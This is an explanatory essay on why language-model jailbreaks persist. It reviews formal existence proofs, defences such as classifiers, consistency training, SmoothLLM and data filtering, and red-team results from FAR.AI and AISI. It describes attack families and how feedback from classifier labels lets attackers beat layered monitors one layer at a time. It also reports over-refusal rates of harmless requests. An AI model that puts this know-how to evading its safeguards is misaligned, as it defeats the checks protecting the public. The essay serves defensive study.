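In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements without a proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, applies Gregory Chaitin's later version of this result to the rules that decide which prompts an AI system blocks. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, presented the article as proof that some prompt can always make an AI system disregard its rules (*Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*).

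Chaitin's argument concerns the shortest program that can output a given string. Suppose a checker could prove, for some blocked prompt, that every program that outputs it is longer than *n* bits. A search program could go through all blocked prompts and possible proofs until it found such a proof, then output the prompt. The search program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. For a large enough *n*, the search program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove the statement for any blocked prompt when *n* is that large, even though the statement is true of some.

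The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the system will let it through. The search in the proof even takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. Chaitin's argument applies unchanged to a policy that blocks every prompt, even though no prompt gets past that policy. Such a policy would be useless, but it shows that Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks does not follow from the theorem.

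Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap. When the set of prompts is finite, the statement is false for every prompt once *n* is large enough, and the theorem then holds only because a checker cannot prove a false statement.

The practical case for the conclusion is stronger than the proof. Vassilev points out that a question about how people break bank encryption could be historical, academic or criminal, and that there are endless ways to create such ambiguity in language. This is again the problem of missing information, which doesn't depend on Gödel.

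### How the proofs relate to the two causes

| Proof | Condition that matters most | Relation to the 2023 account |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | The bad component persists and stays distinguishable | Formalizes the pull of pretraining, part of competing objectives |
| Su and colleagues | Harmful answers remain possible, and rewording can shift the output far enough | Closest to competing objectives, through the KL penalty |
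| Rao and colleagues, perfect detectors | A most powerful model that attackers can jailbreak exists | Independent of both causes |
| Rao and colleagues, weaker judges | A less capable model misses some jailbreaks | Resembles mismatched generalization |
| Ball and colleagues | The filter runs much faster than the model | Independent of how the model was trained |
| Vassilev | The rules form a fixed system of proof | Independent of both causes |

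The log-odds formula does not establish whether any context can make refusal unlikely enough to outweigh the reward for refusing. The mixture theorem gives conditions under which such a context exists. However, the theorem has no separate term for following instructions, and the prompts it guarantees exist are long samples of bad behaviour rather than disguised requests.

None of the proofs fully formalizes mismatched generalization. Su and colleagues formalize part of it by assuming that a model can give sensible answers to prompts absent from its pretraining data. But none of the proofs models how far refusal generalizes beyond the safety examples. A proof of mismatched generalization would have to connect the safety examples a developer provides to the range of readable inputs that the model refuses.

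Rao and colleagues' claim about weaker judges and Ball and colleagues' theorem both resemble safety-capability parity, since in each case the model can read something that its guard cannot. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, the guard is a filter with less computing time than the model, so better safety data would not close the gap. The theorem would hold even if developers eliminated both causes that Wei and colleagues proposed.

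### Existence and the cost of discovery

A proof that a working prompt exists doesn't give an attacker a way to find it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible prompts of 40 tokens, so an attacker who knew that one of them worked still couldn't feasibly try them all.

An existence proof establishes only that some prompt works, not how much it would cost an attacker to find one. If a share *q* of the prompts an attacker can generate would work, and each costs *c* to test, the expected cost of finding one is *c*/*q*. At one cent per test, that is $10 if one prompt in 1,000 works and $10 million if one in a billion does. The attacker's method of generating prompts might also never produce a working one, in which case *q* is zero.

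Wolf and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition limiting how much the log-probability ratio varies, most sufficiently long passages generated by P₋ will misalign the model. This result is more useful to an attacker, because anyone with access to P₋ could find such a passage quickly. Attackers don't have P₋, but the Llama experiments show that a fine-tuned copy of the model can sometimes replace it. This gives little advantage against an open model, because someone who can fine-tune it can train away its refusals instead of jailbreaking it. Outsiders often cannot make such a copy of a closed model.

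In the theorem by Ball and colleagues, the attacker can produce malicious prompts about as quickly as innocent ones, but only for a model that unlocks them.

Vassilev notes that the Gödel-based proof gives attackers no method. Even if its conclusion held, the prompt that escaped a fixed set of rules might be too long to find or might draw out nothing useful. The developer could also add a rule once someone found it. Vassilev recommends continually updating the rules, constantly searching for new attacks, and planning how to limit the damage when one succeeds.

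According to NIST, the aim is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can afford. Finding and using unknown flaws in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state, but Vassilev expects AI systems to be harder to protect because they accept everyday language. Tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that many published defences fall well short of this aim against an attacker with ample computing power. The proofs do not estimate the cost of attacking a deployed model, so developers have to measure it by having people attack the model.

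## Defences aimed at the causes, and how far they have held

A defence can be worth having even if it never removes every jailbreak, as long as it makes the remaining ones hard to find. Wei and colleagues proposed two ways to do better than patching individual exploits.

Safety-capability parity is the requirement that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they guard. Wei and colleagues expected the gap between models and simpler safety mechanisms to widen, because a more capable model might hide a harmful answer inside innocent-looking text. Human reviewers may also struggle to judge disguised material without help. Attackers can also use the model's own abilities against it. In one of the 2023 attacks, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in each request, and the researchers disguised them.

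The second proposal is to build human values into the model from pretraining onward, so that later training doesn't have to work against what the model has already learned. Parity mainly addresses mismatched generalization, while this one mainly addresses competing objectives. Wei and colleagues tested neither, but developers have since adopted several defences that apply parts of them.

### Safe answers in place of refusals

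In 2025 OpenAI introduced safe completions in place of flat refusals. A model asked about a poison, for instance, might describe the symptoms and treatment but not how to make the poison. This addresses the conflict between helpfulness and safety, because a safe answer can earn some of the helpfulness reward that a refusal loses.

Safe completions may also reduce the pressure from pretraining. A refusal is unlikely to follow an opening that agrees to help, but a safe answer can follow one and still omit the harmful part. In the invented example from the log-odds formula, a difficult context lowered the reference model's log-odds of refusing from −3 to −10, and the trained model refused 12 percent of the time. If the same context lowered the log-odds of a safe answer only to −6, the trained model would answer safely 88 percent of the time with the same reward gap.

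OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how the balance between safety and over-refusal has shifted across four OpenAI models. OpenAI measured the models' responses to biology prompts without the separate filters that protect its products. Dual-use requests are those with both legitimate and harmful applications.

| Model | Unsafe answers to severe requests | Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
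|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. The next two models gave more unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests, as one would expect if the objectives compete. But the trade-off is not fixed, since GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.2 on both severe and harmless requests and only slightly worse on dual-use ones. The figures reflect everything that changed between models, including examples OpenAI added near the boundary between refusal and over-refusal, so they do not isolate the effect of safe completions.

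Safe completions leave the coverage gap open, because when a request takes an unfamiliar form, the model still has to recognize which details would be harmful. They also don't stop someone from combining several safe answers into a harmful result.

### Classifiers outside the model

A classifier that only labels text as acceptable or harmful does not have to follow a user's instructions or complete an answer, so competing objectives affect it much less. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, check both prompts and answers in this way. The developer still has to choose how strict the classifier should be, and a stricter one blocks more legitimate questions, but adding conflicting instructions to a prompt does not change that setting.

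Mismatched generalization remains a problem because a classifier also learns from examples. If those examples include only plain requests and a few encodings, the classifier may miss a request in another encoding. A small classifier may also be unable to read everything the main model can. A developer could use a classifier as capable as the main model, but running it on every message would roughly double the computation.

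OpenAI reduces this extra computation for GPT-5.6 by checking messages in two stages. A fast classifier flags messages about biology or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about where the flagged content falls in a written list of threats, and blocks high-risk answers. If the second model uses as much computation per message as the main one but receives only 2 percent of messages, it adds about 2 percent to the total. However, harmful messages that the first stage misses never reach the second. If each stage catches 95 percent of the harmful messages it receives, the system catches about 90 percent.

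For Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also trained classifiers on the main model's activations. If a classifier detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. This brings the safeguard closer to parity with the model and requires little extra computation. A model that can decode a Base64 request presumably represents the request's meaning in its activations, so the classifier does not need to decode it again. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

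In the small open models that Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied, persuasive rewording often removed the harm signal. If large commercial models behave similarly, a classifier that relies on that signal would miss some persuasion attacks.

In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system flagged 94.8 percent of the harmful biology examples and 80.6 percent of the harmful cybersecurity examples. In cybersecurity, the check on prompts caught 74.9 percent and the check on the model's output caught 79.8 percent. If the two checks had missed examples independently, at least one would have caught about 95 percent. Together they caught only 80.6 percent, so they probably missed mostly the same examples.

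A second layer of protection adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the first. Three independent layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 0.1 percent, but three layers that all miss the same attacks would still miss 10 percent. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs.

Cybersecurity may be harder to monitor partly because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions, so a prompt may not contain enough information to tell them apart. OpenAI therefore also gives verified security researchers and biologists access to some abilities that it withholds from other users, looks for suspicious patterns across conversations, and can suspend accounts.

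OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they can interfere with ordinary users' harmless work. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Determined attackers can also get past classifiers. Zhu and colleagues showed that an automated attack could evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers on at least 92 percent of 25 harmful biology prompts, with little loss of accuracy on their separate biology tests.

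### Training a model to ignore a disguise

Consistency training uses a model's response to a plain request to correct its response to a disguised one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and receives the plain harmful request *x*. The other, the student, receives a jailbreak version *x*′ and writes an answer. For each token *y* of that answer, the researchers calculate

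log π_student(*y*|*x*′, earlier tokens) − log π_teacher(*y*|*x*, earlier tokens)

and train the student to make this difference smaller on average. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.001. The difference is about 6.8, so training makes the student less likely to begin that way.

The difference, averaged over the student's own answers, is a KL divergence. Reducing it trains the model to respond to the disguised request as it does to the plain one, which it refuses. In the invented log-odds example, the target would be to refuse the disguised request with the same 99.3 percent probability as the plain one.

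In an older form of consistency training, the teacher writes its refusals before training begins, and the student learns to copy them. Han and colleagues argue that this encourages the student to memorize surface features of the training examples. In their method, the student generates new answers throughout training, and the teacher scores them.

The researchers trained three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on 100 harmful requests and on versions of those requests disguised with published jailbreaks. They then tested the models on 100 other requests disguised in the same way. Before training, the jailbreaks succeeded on 32, 38 and 36 percent of requests. After training, they succeeded on 0, 0 and 1 percent with the new method, and on 0, 4 and 0 percent with the older one.

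The two methods differed more when the attacks were adaptive. Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for drawing out harmful answers. According to their detailed results, it succeeded 97 percent of the time on average against the undefended models, 5 percent against the older method and almost never against the new one. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the older method. Its abstract reports an average defence success rate of 87 percent, while its introduction reports 87 percent as the attacker's success rate.

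The older method also damaged gpt-oss-20b much more than the new one did, reducing its accuracy to below 10 percent on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following and making it refuse more harmless requests. The new method requires more computation, because the student must write new answers at every step and the teacher must score them.

Consistency training can address both causes. The student learns to respond the same way to *x* and *x*′, whether they differ by a fictional setting that adds pressure against refusing or by an encoding absent from the safety data. But the developer has to supply the disguises. Han and colleagues trained and tested on the same general kind of jailbreak, so their results do not show whether training on fictional settings would protect a model against encoded requests or other languages. Their attacking model was also small and trained for a fixed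 number of rounds, so it was a weaker attacker than a resourceful person would be.

The method also depends on the teacher. If the teacher answers the plain request, the student has no refusal to copy. Shallow safety alignment in the teacher may also limit what the student learns. Once the student has begun a harmful answer, the teacher predicts the next word from that same opening, and a teacher with shallow alignment will probably continue the answer. Most of the correction would then fall on the first few words, so a developer might still need separate training to make the student refuse after it has begun a harmful answer.

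### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A model that reasons before it answers may be able to apply its safety training to unfamiliar inputs. If it works out that an encoded message is a request for help with a weapon, it can apply the rule it learned from plain requests about weapons, even if no safety example used that encoding. The ability that lets it decode the message also helps it refuse, which is a form of parity between safety and capability. OpenAI says that its reasoning models follow its policies more closely and better resist attempts to bypass them. Reasoning also adds computation to each answer.

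Reasoning does not help if the model reaches the wrong conclusion, as o1-preview did when it treated harmful past-tense requests as questions about history. A false but plausible justification could also mislead a model that reasons carefully, since the model often cannot check it.

OpenAI's tests do not suggest that recent improvements in reasoning have by themselves made its models much more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer safeguards, using strategies that adapt and escalate over a conversation. Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors, particularly GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional because it is still revising the test.

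### Guarantees that hold for one form of attack

Some defences process the prompt before the model sees it and come with a mathematical guarantee. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, up to a limit *d*, and passes each shortened version to a filter. If an attacker has added no more than *d* tokens to the end of a plain harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the plain request. The defence therefore detects these attacks at least as reliably as its filter detects plain requests. If the harmful purpose is spread across a whole story, no deletion leaves a plain request, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

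SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. If the changes break the attack in any one copy with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that they break it in at least half of *N* copies is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence works 99.4 percent of the time. With an α of 0.05, it works less than once in 15,000 attempts. Strings that an automated search has produced tend to be fragile, so α can be high for them. Changing a few letters seldom alters the meaning of a story, so for a fluent jailbreak α is close to zero and voting cannot help.

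In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) examined the assumptions behind these and four other defences. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3 percent without a defence and ranged from 10.7 to 16.0 percent across the five defences designed for single prompts. Before looking at the results, they predicted that the amount of text Erase-and-Check deleted would make no difference, and the average success rate was 13.2 percent at all three settings.

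The sixth defence monitors a conversation for signs of growing harm. Pratap and colleagues tested it on attacks that spread a request over four turns, and it missed 87.9 percent of the successful ones. Each message looked harmless, so the evidence the method relies on never built up.

Pratap and colleagues also report that defences raised the attack success rate in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence. With SmoothLLM, for example, the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 percent. This finding is less secure, because the measured rate also changed when a defence did not intervene. That defence flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It flagged no prompts, so it could not have changed any answers, yet the measured success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24 to 11 percent. Some of the apparent harm from the other defences may therefore be due to chance.

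Four of the six models refused all 100 single prompts with no defence added. Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1 accounted for nearly all the successful prompts, whichever defence the researchers added, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence. Defences like Erase-and-Check cover one narrow form of attack and leave the model's own safety training unchanged. The tests were not difficult, because the prompts were publicly available and not adapted to any defence.

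### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. If this works, both causes matter less, because a prompt that gets past the model's refusal gets a vague or wrong answer. An attack success rate that ignores accuracy would not reflect this benefit.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested training data filtering on protein models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, so someone who can retrain a model may be able to restore what the developer left out. Protein models differ from chat models in what they learn and how people use them, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

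Filtering training data is difficult when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. A model that has learned to find security flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker. OpenAI filters harmful content from GPT-5.6's training data but still classifies all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. A model may also be able to find the missing facts on the internet or in documents a user supplies.

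Filtering removes facts, while the second proposal by Wei and colleagues was to build in values during pretraining. A filtered model might still answer a harmful request readily but incorrectly, whereas a model with suitable values would be more inclined to refuse even if it knew the answer.

### Tests of four models in July 2026

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, in five risk domains including biological weapons and cybersecurity. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

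| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Total | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The Grok and Gemini results agree with Wei and colleagues' 2023 finding that combining simple techniques makes strong attacks. If each attack counts only once in these totals, 77 percent of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Knowing which techniques work well together evidently makes a large difference.

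For the other two models, none of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, which implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 percent of attacks assembled the same way would be universal. This estimate does not cover techniques outside the collection. FAR.AI left out more expensive attacks that change in response to the model, and it does not describe the two models as secure. Its cost figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software.

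FAR.AI attributes the strong results to several independent layers of protection. It also says that every weakness it found in the other two models belongs to a known class of attack, against which other developers already have working defences. If so, developers can protect a model well against known families of attack, as the rapid-response experiment suggested. Given the hundredfold difference in cost, an attacker who fails with one model may do better to try another company's.

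### Why AISI broke a model that FAR.AI could not

AISI reached a very different result with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, which has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own product. AISI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

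The most important difference between the two tests is probably feedback. AISI could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Suppose a system has three independent layers and 1 percent of the attacker's variations get past each one. Without feedback, the attacker needs a variation that passes all three at once, and only one in a million does. An attacker who can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can work on each layer separately, needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in all. Real layers are not so separable, but the example shows how experts with inside information could succeed in hours where an expensive search without it found nothing.

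AISI also revised its attacks over several rounds, while FAR.AI used a set of published techniques. OpenAI worked on the jailbreaks from AISI's earlier rounds before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9. FAR.AI published its results on July 29, so it may have tested a version with more of the fixes.

The choice of domain explains less of the difference. AISI's jailbreaks were in cybersecurity, where OpenAI's monitoring missed the most harmful examples, but FAR.AI tested cybersecurity too. AISI and FAR.AI may also have set different thresholds for what counts as a universal jailbreak.

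Neither test measures how much time or money a skilled outsider would need to succeed. AISI had access that made its task easier than an outsider's, while FAR.AI used only public techniques, so its attacks were weaker than a determined expert's. Such an expert could need far more than AISI's few hours of work, or could succeed for less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI spent in its failed attempt.

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, and tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0 percent. Since the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, most of the drop came from the safeguards. Further fixes reduced the figure to zero, though that result covers only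 this attack.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker would rise exponentially. For example, if each of 50 exchanges had a 95 percent chance of success, only about 8 percent of attackers would get through all 50 without a failure. But an attacker who can retry a blocked exchange would need only about 53 attempts on average. The effort rises exponentially only if a failure has lasting consequences, such as the loss of an account or the work done so far.

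### Rising cost and recurring jailbreaks

AISI's earlier results also show safeguards improving but still failing. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. However, finding one for biological misuse took experts about 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

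This comparison covers two models and one kind of harm, and AISI found such increases only for certain models and categories of request. The hours needed also depend on the testers' access. In earlier tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed and switched off individual protections when asked. An outsider without that access would presumably have needed longer.

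Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort rather than to more capable models. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097). This supports Wei and colleagues' claim that scaling alone would not solve the problem, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of scaling, because the models also differed in how much their developers had invested in safety.

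Newer models have still been jailbroken. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before it tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

These results do not contradict the 2023 account. Wei and colleagues predicted that jailbreaks would persist as long as developers kept the same basic training methods, but they did not predict that jailbreaks would stay easy to find. If the share of prompts that work drops 40-fold, finding a jailbreak takes about 40 times as many attempts but is still possible.

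Much of the progress has also come from safeguards outside the model, while the account covers only the model's own refusals. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol resists jailbreaks about as well as its predecessor when these outer safeguards are off, and it gives unsafe answers in biology slightly more often. Its stronger protection seems to come mainly from classifiers and monitoring, which can stop a harmful answer without resolving the conflict between objectives that produced it.

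The persistence of jailbreaks is only modest evidence that competing objectives and mismatched generalization cause them, though. Experts with inside access might keep finding weaknesses in any complicated system, even one whose faults had other causes. AISI also had to get past several separate safeguards to succeed against GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's account of the tests does not explain why each one failed.

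Developers are preparing to rank jailbreaks by severity as well as fix them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of a framework for assessing jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to Kumari, assessors consider what restricted capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. On the last measure, a jailbreak that took experts with inside access several hours to find should rank well below one that anyone could assemble from public techniques for $58. The Forum invited comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.
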